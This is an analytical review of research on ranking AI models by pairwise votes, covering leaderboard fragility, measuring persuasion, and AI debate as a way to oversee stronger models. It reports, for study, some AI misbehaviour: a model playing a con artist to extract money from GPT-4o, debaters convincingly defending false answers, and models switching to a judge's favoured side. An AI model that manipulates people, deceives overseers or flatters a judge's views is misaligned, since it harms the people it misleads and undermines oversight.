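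Even a ranking based on tens of thousands of votes can depend on a handful of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In one set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the leader. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and removing them moved it from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

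Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversing votes and adding new ones:

| Votes | Removals needed, Huang and colleagues | Removals needed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 2 of 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, machine judge | 9 of 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
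| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

The two studies disagree because neither can try every possible set of votes. Each number is the size of a set that works, and a smaller one may exist. For WebDev Arena, 179 is far from the minimum, since Huang and colleagues needed only 18 votes.

The removal test differs from sampling error because collecting more votes at the same win rate shrinks sampling error but doesn't change the share of votes that must be removed to reverse the ranking. Suppose A beats B with 51% of 10,000 votes. Removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, puts B ahead. With a million votes and the same 51%, reversing the ranking takes 20,001 removals, which is still about 2%, but A's lead has grown from 2 standard errors to 20, so chance can no longer explain it. A ranking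 can therefore fail the removal test and still almost certainly be right about what its voters prefer.

Random changes have much less effect because they mostly cancel out. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which moving two models by up to five places required replacing 10% of all votes at random.

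The two-vote result mostly shows that the leaders were almost level. If a model has 5,000 votes with an average p(1 − p) of 0.2, removing one loss in a vote it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by 0.95/1,000 on the log-odds scale, or about a sixth of an Elo point. Removing two such votes can therefore reverse only a lead of a fraction of a point. With 5,000 votes on each model, the interval for the gap would be about ±15 points, so the votes could not establish which model was better even before any were removed.

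The test is more informative when the intervals do separate the models. Huang and colleagues found that, on some leaderboards, removing a small share of votes ended a model's sole lead in an interval-based ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder target, requiring the lower-ranked model to finish far enough ahead that the two intervals no longer overlapped. That took 13 times as many changes on average, but was still possible on several datasets by changing fewer than 5% of the votes.

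MT-Bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. But MT-Bench ranks only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make its ranking more robust. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. Dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team, which makes that ranking about as fragile as some of the AI ones.

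Removal tests are most useful for assessing the risk from bad votes, which don't behave like random error. If a few hundred votes might come from bots or from people who recognise a company's model, a site should know whether that many could change its leader. The test also identifies the votes worth inspecting. GPT-5.1 classified both influential Chatbot Arena votes as unlike a typical user's preference. That is not enough reason to delete them, because people with unusual preferences are part of the population that the ranking describes, and deleting votes because they change the result would be another form of selection.

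## Whether pairwise votes measure persuasion

Researchers use "persuasiveness" for three different measurements. Perceived persuasiveness is a reader's opinion of a text, such as a vote on which of two messages is more convincing. A debate verdict is a judge's choice of which side argued better. To measure attitude change, researchers randomly assign people either to read a message or talk to a chatbot, or to a control group that does neither, and then compare what the two groups believe or do.

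Only the third measurement requires anyone to change their mind. Suppose 60% of readers support a policy and 40% oppose it. Message A is a rousing speech for supporters, and message B answers the opponents' main worry. If all supporters vote for A as more persuasive and all opponents vote for B, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points. But supporters already agree, so A raises their support by only one point on a 100-point scale, and it doesn't affect opponents. B raises opponents' support by 10 points and doesn't affect supporters. Averaged over all readers, A raises support by 0.6 points and B by 4.

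Debate verdicts differ from both of the other measurements. A judge can decide that one side argued better and still believe the other. The debaters also defend opposite conclusions, so the verdict depends partly on who had the easier case.

### What would let votes stand in for attitude change

A vote-based ranking can replace a ranking by attitude change if the two put the same competitors in roughly the same order, among similar people and on similar topics. Researchers often offer weaker evidence, which is that people who rate a message highly also tend to change their minds more. That can be true even when the ratings pick the wrong message:

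| Message | Three readers' ratings out of 10 | The same readers' attitude change | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | 4 |

Across the six readers, ratings and attitude change correlate at 0.83, but the higher-rated message changed attitudes less. This can easily happen when some people are more ready to change than others. A smoker who is about to quit may praise an anti-smoking advert and then quit, even if the advert had no effect.

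The relevant correlation is therefore across messages, or across AI models if the aim is to rank models. It is hard to establish in studies that compare only a few models. With five models, only a perfect match between the two rankings is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With ten models, the rank correlation must reach about 0.65, and with twenty about 0.45. Even a significant correlation doesn't show that one ranking can replace the other.

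### PERSUASIO

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' votes with formal debate outcomes for the same 22 competitors. Thirteen were computer science students at the University of Liverpool. The other nine were three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium, one debating alone, one as a team of cooperating agents, and one as a team that could also look up political arguments in a database.

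The competitors held 192 debates on the PERSUASIO platform: 144 between AI systems, 36 between a student and an AI system, and 12 between students. All were about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one side assigned a left-wing position and the other a right-wing one. The rules came from logician Henry Prakken's formal theory of persuasion dialogues. Debaters could make a claim, ask why, give reasons, question, concede or retract, and the platform recorded each debater's commitments. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's original claim or retracting their own. Debates that reached 40 turns without a winner were draws, as were debates involving a student that reached 30 minutes.

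For the readers' ranking, Robinson and colleagues showed people two four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked in which one "Speaker A" argued more persuasively. Speaker A held the same political position in both. They drew six pairs of excerpts for each of the 231 possible pairs of competitors, and seven people judged each pair of excerpts. In total, 3,234 people made 9,702 judgments. The researchers then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these votes and another to the debate results.

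All nine AI systems ranked above all thirteen students in the readers' votes. The debate results gave a different order:

| Competitor | Rank in readers' votes | Rank by debate results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, team with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok-3, team with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o alone | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral Medium alone | 8 | 2 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

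Krippendorff's α between the two full rankings was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Robinson and colleagues conclude that AI systems sound more persuasive than their reasoning justifies.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported. If the nine AI systems were no different from the students, they would take the top nine places by luck about once in 500,000 tries. The nine are variants of only three models, but even if each model is counted as one competitor, the three would take the top three of 16 places by luck only once in 560 tries.

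The claim about reasoning is much weaker. The AI systems still did better than the students in the debate results, with an average rank of 8.0 against 13.9. (Robinson and colleagues write that humans took six of the top ten places, but their published ranking has five.) The debate results are also a poor measure of logic, because no independent judge checked the arguments and a debater who reasons badly can avoid losing by never conceding. AI models trained to be agreeable may concede too readily, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge.

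The ranking by debate results is also very imprecise. Robinson and colleagues give no confidence intervals. They say that 192 debates are enough because that exceeds n ln n, which is 68 for 22 competitors, but, as explained earlier, theorems of that kind leave out a constant and don't guarantee precise ranks. The thirteen students filled 60 debate places, fewer than five each on average. Even against opponents of known strength, five debates leave an uncertainty of roughly ±300 Elo points, so Student 10's first place could easily be luck. Mistral Medium was the only AI that never debated a student, so its position relative to the students depends entirely on shared AI opponents.

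This noise makes the agreement of 0.41 hard to interpret. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of competitors (38%) in opposite orders. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 6% of the time, so 0.41 is only weak evidence that the two are related. But noise in the debate results would lower the agreement even if the true orders were the same. The study therefore doesn't show how far readers' votes and debate outcomes really differ.

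The readers' ranking is more precise than the ranking by debate results, but less precise than it would be if all 9,702 votes were independent. Readers agreed with each other only slightly (α = 0.188). If we treat that figure as the correlation between two votes on the same excerpts, the 42 votes on each pair of competitors carry about as much information as 42 / (1 + 6 × 0.19), or 20 independent votes. That is too few to rank most pairs using only the votes between them. But each competitor has 882 votes in all, equivalent to about 410 independent ones, which reduces the uncertainty in its score to roughly ±34 Elo points.

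That figure still doesn't account for the small number of debates, a problem that more readers wouldn't fix. Each student appeared in 126 excerpts drawn from about five conversations, so a student who argued unusually badly that afternoon would look bad in all the excerpts.

Robinson and colleagues point out that the rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each almost matched the overall ranking (agreement of 0.92 to 0.99). Some of that agreement is automatic, since each group's votes count toward the overall ranking and left-leaning readers cast about half of all votes. But right-leaning readers cast only 14% of the votes, and their ranking still had an agreement of 0.92. The overall ranking is therefore fairly stable, even though readers often disagreed about single excerpts.

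Nobody asked the readers for their views on healthcare, immigration or welfare before and after reading. PERSUASIO compares perceived persuasiveness with a record of who gave up, and neither measures attitude change.

### Lessons from health campaigns

Designers of health campaigns have faced the same problem for decades. They often can't afford to test every advert's effect on behaviour, so they show several to a small audience and use the one that people rate as most effective.

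Much of the evidence for this practice is of the weaker kind. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness* (2007), a meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, found an average correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and outcomes such as attitudes. But that correlation is between people, so it doesn't show whether the ratings identify the better message.

In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages with both ratings and measured effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 66%. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −0.05.

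In published replies, Joseph Cappella defended perceived effectiveness as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness, and Kevin Davis and Jennifer Duke pointed to the real-world success of public health campaigns. But a campaign can work without having chosen its best advert. Seth Noar and colleagues, who also replied, later reviewed six studies that followed smokers over time. Smokers' ratings of anti-smoking messages predicted their intentions to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and their quitting (0.20), but these are again correlations between people.

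A better defence of ratings is that actual effects are also hard to measure. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The typical difference in persuasiveness was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a correlation of about 0.10). If two messages differ by that much and 100 people read each, the experiment will rank them in the wrong order 8% of the time. If the difference is only a quarter as large, the experiment will be wrong 36% of the time, and even perfect ratings would match its results in only 64% of pairs. Noise could therefore explain much of O'Keefe's result, but only if most of the pairs were nearly equal, in which case choosing between them hardly matters.

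O'Keefe and Hoeken also found that the option that works better on average doesn't reliably work better in a new study, even when researchers specify the conditions in advance. This is a problem for any single persuasiveness score, whether it comes from votes or from attitude change, because an AI model whose style is more persuasive than another's on one topic may be less so on a different topic.

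Attitudes are a much better guide to behaviour than ratings are to attitudes. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compared outcomes within 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Researchers who can't observe behaviour can therefore learn a lot by asking about attitudes, provided they have a comparison group. Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues used such a design in *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping adverts or control videos on three occasions, and measured both perceived and actual effectiveness.

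Language models that rate persuasiveness do about as badly as O'Keefe's human raters. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. One reply in each pair had changed the poster's view, and the other was an unsuccessful reply on the same subject. Five language models, including OpenAI's o3, scored each reply out of ten for persuasiveness. The successful reply got the higher score in only 54% to 57% of pairs. Asking the models to compare the two replies directly didn't help, because they tended to pick the second one whatever it said. Prompting them to analyse specific persuasion techniques improved their predictions.

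This test may underrate the language models. A reply that failed to convince one poster might have convinced many other readers, and the poster may have changed their mind partly because of other comments. But a persuasiveness score is supposed to help predict whose mind a message will change.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentile

The *o1 system card* (2024), OpenAI's report on safety tests of its o1 model, describes how OpenAI used the same forum to compare the persuasiveness of its models with that of people. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, and asked its models to reply to the posts. Human raters then saw a post with one reply, written by either a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one,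 and called this the model's percentile.

The percentile is a win rate against human replies, although OpenAI calculated it from separate ratings instead of direct votes. It measures perceived persuasiveness, because the raters were not the people whose views the replies were meant to change, and the score didn't depend on whether the raters' own views changed.

GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between 80% and 90%. OpenAI defined clearly superhuman performance as a score above 95%, and rated o1's persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI's summary describes o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive to human-written text". That description is odd, because o1 beat human replies more than 80% of the time.

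A win rate becomes less informative as it approaches 100%, because large differences in strength take up very little of the scale:

| Win rate against human replies | Equivalent lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 80% | 241 |
| 90% | 382 |
| 95% | 511 |
| 99% | 798 |

If the Bradley–Terry formula held, a model at 90% would beat a model at 80% in 69% of direct comparisons. Both figures fall in the range that OpenAI reported for all four models. A much better model could score only a few percentage points higher.

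The five-point scale may lower the maximum percentile further. Suppose one in ten human replies gets a 5. An AI model that always got a 5 would tie with those replies and beat the rest. Its percentile would be 95% if ties count as half a win and 90% if they don't count as wins, so even a model with perfect scores could not pass the threshold for superhuman persuasion.

Beating more than 95% of human replies wouldn't show that a model outperforms the best human writers either. A model could beat 96% of human replies and lose to the other 4%. To test that claim, OpenAI would have needed to compare the model with only the best replies.

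OpenAI's direct comparisons were better at telling models apart. In a second test, people imagined reading two short political messages from different models on social media and picked the more persuasive one. Both messages answered the same prompt and took the same side, so neither model had the easier case. A version of o1 without safety training won 47.1% of these comparisons against GPT-4o. In OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, published early in 2025, o1 won 53.3%. The two results differ by 43 Elo points and put the models in opposite orders. OpenAI used the latest public version of GPT-4o as the opponent, so it may have changed between the tests. If each test had fewer than about 500 votes, chance could also explain the difference.

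OpenAI soon dropped the percentile, though the o3-mini card first put the company's models in the 80% to 90% range again. In late February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research*, the safety report for a model that browses the web and writes reports, still listed the ChangeMyView test. It added that the company was reconsidering its approach because real persuasion risks also depend on how someone personalizes content, distributes it and presents it over time. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* left the test out and kept only two games in which one AI model tries to manipulate another.

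In one of those games, a model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has $100. GPT-4.5 received a payment most often, in 57% of conversations, but it asked for only two or three dollars. Deep research without browsing took the largest share of the money, 21%. So even when a test measures actions instead of opinions, the ranking can depend on whether it counts how often a model is paid or how much it gets. Because the target was GPT-4o, neither result shows how often the same approach would work on people.

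In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the dangers the company tests for before releasing a model. OpenAI now handles persuasion through rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive abilities.

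### Randomised trials of AI persuasion

Randomised trials measure attitude change directly. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest so far on political issues, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults. Compared with a control group, conversations with an AI model moved people's agreement with a political statement by about 9 percentage points on average, and by about 16 points under the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

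An 85% win rate against human replies could go with a large change in readers' beliefs or with none, whereas a 9-point change in attitude is an estimate of the conversation's effect on the people in the trial. That estimate still depends on the topic and on their starting attitudes, because someone who already agrees completely can't move further. Participants also report their attitudes on a survey, and some may shift their answers because they can guess what the researchers are looking for.

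Trials and votes can also differ on how AI models compare with people. In three experiments with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that messages written by language models changed attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax about as much as messages written by ordinary people. Readers in the PERSUASIO study, by contrast, ranked every AI system above every student. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but given the trial results, it would be risky to read the PERSUASIO ranking as evidence that AI systems change more minds than people do.

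None of these studies ranked one set of AI models by both votes and attitude change, so there is no good test of whether the two rankings agree. The only overlap is that Robinson and colleagues and Hackenburg and colleagues both tested Grok-3 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. PERSUASIO's readers ranked GPT-4o on its own third and Grok-3 on its own ninth. In the trials, Grok-3 moved people by about 9 points and that version of GPT-4o by slightly less. The topics and formats differed and the gap in the trials was small, so this is only weak evidence that the rankings may differ. A later version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, moved people by about 12 points, more than either Grok-3 or GPT-4.5. How a company trains a model after its basic training can therefore greatly change how persuasive it is, and a ranking by either method may be out of date once the company updates the model.

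### When votes are enough

The main advantage of votes is cost. If readers prefer one model's messages to another's 60% of the time, about 190 independent votes are enough to detect the preference with 80% power. A trial needs far more people, because attitudes vary widely for reasons that have nothing to do with the message. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's starting views:

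| True difference between two models' effects | People needed per model |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,300 |
| 2 points | 1,600 |
| 4 points | 390 |
| 10 points | 63 |

To detect a 2-point difference between any two models chosen in advance, a trial of 20 models would need about 31,000 people. Votes can also compare texts that differ only slightly, because the same reader sees both and their general views affect both about equally.

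Pairwise votes work particularly well for judging something that readers can see in the text. In *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) wanted to measure how boldly scientists describe their findings, separately from how good the findings are. They had a language model rewrite the abstract of a machine learning paper in the styles of 30 characters, from cautious to visionary, keeping the methods and results the same. GPT-4o then judged which of two abstracts made the stronger claims. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 8,700 such comparisons to give each character a score, then placed 8,485 real abstracts on the same scale by comparing each with its 30 rewritten versions.

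The scores were stable. When Qiu and colleagues split the characters into two random groups of 15 and scored the papers separately with each, the rank correlation averaged 0.89. Bolder abstracts also went on to receive more citations and media attention, even after the researchers accounted for reviewers' opinions of the papers. This links the votes to something people later did, a kind of outside evidence that persuasiveness votes usually lack. It doesn't prove persuasion, because scientists who write boldly may also promote their work more.

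Votes are enough when the question is perceived persuasiveness, for example when an editor wants to know which of two drafts readers find more convincing. They are also useful for narrowing a long list of messages or models before a trial, as long as the trial includes some with low vote scores. Otherwise, the trial can't show whether a low-scoring message was more effective than the favourites.

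Before using votes in place of a trial, researchers need to show that rankings from votes and trials agree for similar models, topics and audiences, and they need to check again when the models change. OpenAI had no such check to support the 95% threshold in its ChangeMyView test. A safety threshold is meant to mark the point where an AI model could change many people's beliefs, so a company that sets one needs an estimate of attitude change, with a control group and a confidence interval.

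## Whether winning a debate goes with telling the truth

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two copies of a system defend opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't answer it alone decides which side won. Developers then train the system to win these debates. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. If one debater invents a fact, the other can point this out, and the judge only has to check that one point. Honest answers would then win more often, so training a system to win would also train it to be honest.

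An Elo rating from such debates can't show whether this hope is justified, because it counts wins without regard to which side was right.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

Besides a debater's win rate, researchers can measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the answer known to be correct. Suppose a debater defends the true answer in half of its debates and a false answer in the other half. It wins a share a of the debates in which it has the true side, and a share b of those in which it has the false side. Its win rate is then

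win rate = (a + b) / 2

When the debater has the true side, the judge is right if the debater wins, which happens with probability a. When it has the false side, the judge is right if the debater loses, which happens with probability 1 − b. The average of the two is

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 = 1/2 + (a − b) / 2

Win rate depends on the sum of a and b, and accuracy on the difference between them, so neither number determines the other:

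| Wins with the true side (a) | Wins with the false side (b) | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 80% | 60% |

The first three debaters would have the same Elo rating if they faced the same opponents. But the second is equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, so its judges do no better than chance. The third misleads its judges more often than not. The fourth wins far more often than the first, but its judges are less accurate.

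A very high win rate rules out high judge accuracy. Since a can't exceed 1, a debater that wins 90% of its debates must have a b of at least 0.8, which limits judge accuracy to 60%. Researchers therefore usually measure accuracy in self-play, where a model debates a copy of itself. One copy wins each debate, so a and b add up to 1, the win rate is always 50%, and judge accuracy equals a. A ranking of debaters should report both a and b, from which readers can calculate the win rate and judge accuracy.

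### Debates about short stories

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging early test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models read a science fiction story and debated a question about it for three rounds. One defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong answer. The judge hadn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

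The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer, which is correct half the time, while the judge questions it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training from human feedback and says guessing would give 50% accuracy in either format.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
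| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 judgments on 47 questions. The 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate, but easier questions are unlikely to explain all of it.

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, judged by GPT-4-Turbo. They made some debaters more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most convincing. Each debater received an overall Elo rating, plus separate ratings for arguing the correct answer and for arguing the wrong one. Ratings were higher on the correct side, and the gap was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. When debaters argued against copies of themselves on other questions, judge accuracy also rose with the overall rating. By the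 Elo formula, an accuracy of 76% in these debates corresponds to a gap of about 200 points between a debater's correct-side and wrong-side ratings.

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with consultants, who had no opponent. It helped consultants more when they were wrong than when they were right, so b rose faster than a. Judge accuracy therefore fell even though the consultants' win rate rose.

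The judges' mistakes suggest a reason. In 74% of the wrong verdicts on consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to supply that evidence. The most common cause of wrong verdicts on debates, present in 67% of them, was that the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations.

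This advantage may depend on having a text to quote. When Khan and colleagues kept only the arguments, accuracy fell, because debaters with the wrong answer could make things up more easily. When they kept only the quotations, accuracy rose. So the experiment is good evidence that debate helps when a judge can check the debaters' claims, but much weaker evidence that truth has an advantage in argument alone.

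### People and models may prefer different debaters

Khan and colleagues also asked people to judge two debaters with lower ratings. With language models as judges, the best debater, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, had an Elo rating of 141, a version of Claude 2.1 had 79, and a version of GPT-3.5 had −60. The 139-point gap between the last two means Claude 2.1 should win 69% of their debates. Yet people's results with the two were very similar, and people found both clearly less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that different things persuade people and language models.

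That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It comes from 519 judgments, and the researchers compared judge accuracy in debates and the persuasiveness of consultants. They did not rank the debaters by their wins with human judges, and two debaters can produce the same judge accuracy but have different win rates. A direct test would have people and language models judge the same tournament, then compare the two sets of ratings.

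### When the judge can see everything

In the short-story debates, the debaters could read the story but the judge couldn't. A larger 2024 study from Google DeepMind, led by Zachary Kenton, added mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. In these tasks no text was hidden from the judge, but the judge was a weaker model than the debaters. Debate still did better than consultancy, but not reliably better than asking the judge the question directly. Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy by less than in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

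In the third experiment from 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win, again using questions about texts that the judge couldn't see (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate examples. The researchers never rewarded the debaters for judge accuracy, so the improvement was a by-product of learning to win. Consultants that became better at winning didn't make the judge any more accurate.

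Arnesen, Rein and Michael also tested a format in which two consultants defend opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Judges were about 77% accurate, close to the figure for debate. The researchers suggest that either the debaters weren't really refuting each other or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that their language-model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. These findings count against the original argument for debate, which relies on one debater exposing the other's lies. Much of the benefit seems to come from hearing a case for each answer.

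### Arguing for and against one's own view

A debater defending a wrong answer isn't lying if it would give that answer anyway. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits ratings by whether a model was defending its own view, meaning the answer it consistently gave when asked directly. The study used 145 questions without a correct answer, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. Four models debated one another, each taking both sides, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

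All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own view. The difference varied in size, which affected the overall ranking. In debates where the models spoke in turn, OpenAI's o3 had an overall rating of 108 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 6, but the two had almost the same rating when each defended its own view. Most of o3's 102-point lead came from debates in which the models argued against their own views. The overall ratings would therefore mislead someone who wants to know which model is more persuasive when it defends its own view.

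Carro and colleagues conclude that the result supports the claim that lying convincingly is hard. But the judge probably already favored one position on most questions, which weakens that conclusion. It chose the same position on a given question in 84.5% of simultaneous debates and 85.9% of sequential ones, regardless of which debater argued for it. A judge choosing at random would score about 58% and 61%, because the measure counts whichever position won more often.

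If the debaters' views usually matched the judge's, they would win more often with their own view even if they argued no better for it. Suppose the judge picks its preferred position 85% of the time, whatever the debaters say, and a debater's view matches the judge's on 90% of questions. When the debater defends its own view, it wins

0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78% of the time

A debater arguing against its own view wins 22% of the time. The four debaters had much in common; for example, they all consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. But the researchers didn't report the judge's own answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing sincerely from the effect of arguing for what the judge already thought.

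Comparing single arguments gave the opposite result. Carro and colleagues paired arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, and asked a different judge, GPT-5-chat, to compare them outside their debates. The judge more often chose the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt how far this idea from human psychology applies to AI. The less popular side of a moral question may also need more evidence. The change of judge could explain some of the difference from the debate results.

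Before some of the debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described a judge whose values conflicted with the model's own view. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely argued against their own view when they had no description of the judge. So debaters that can choose which answer to defend won't necessarily defend the one they would otherwise give.

### The second speaker's advantage

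In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's latest argument before replying and has the last word. If two debaters are equally good and each speaks second equally often, the second speaker should win about 145 of 290 debates. In five of the six pairings that Carro and colleagues tested, the second speaker won significantly more than that. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing.

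Having both debaters write at the same time removes the second speaker's extra chance to reply. To cancel the judge's position bias, the researchers also had it judge each simultaneous debate in both orders. They couldn't do this with sequential debates, because a reply makes no sense before the argument it answers. Changing the order there requires a new debate in which the other model speaks first.

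### People and AI judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It had 507 participants, some in debate conditions and others in a consultancy condition, and covered ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. About half started with a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a working quantum computer. Participants in the debate conditions chose between two specific claims, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

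In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate gain is less impressive because the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who read the debate and then guessed would also have improved on average. After the debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 67% for accuracy. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between the two groups could be due to chance.

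Results from other participants strengthen the case for debate. Among people who read a debate and then discussed it in a group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, although this gain wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The discussion didn't improve accuracy further. When the researchers combined people's separate votes, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

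For AI judges, the effect of debate depended on the model:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The larger models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, so they had little room to improve, and most were still far more accurate than people afterwards. Gemma, a very small model, fell from fairly accurate to no better than guessing.

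Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or false general belief. When the belief was false, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. A debater could therefore get very different ratings from different judges for the same arguments.

The study also contains a hint that wrong positions can persuade more than right ones. After reading a debate, panels of AI judges discussed it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up correct answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones only 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Panels of three showed the same reversal less clearly.

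This is evidence about how judges influence each other, not about the debaters. Carro and colleagues note that the judges with false beliefs may simply have followed their instructions more firmly. The results still show that copies of one model make a poor jury, since they can talk each other out of the right answer.

### When a critic helps

In many newer experiments, only one debater proposes an answer, a critic responds, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used this format with programming problems and visual logic puzzles, in five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the answer or reject it.

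They scored judges by averaging two measures, one for recognizing correct answers and one for recognizing wrong answers, so that a judge who accepted everything would do badly. They also checked how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves:

| Debater and judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
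|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
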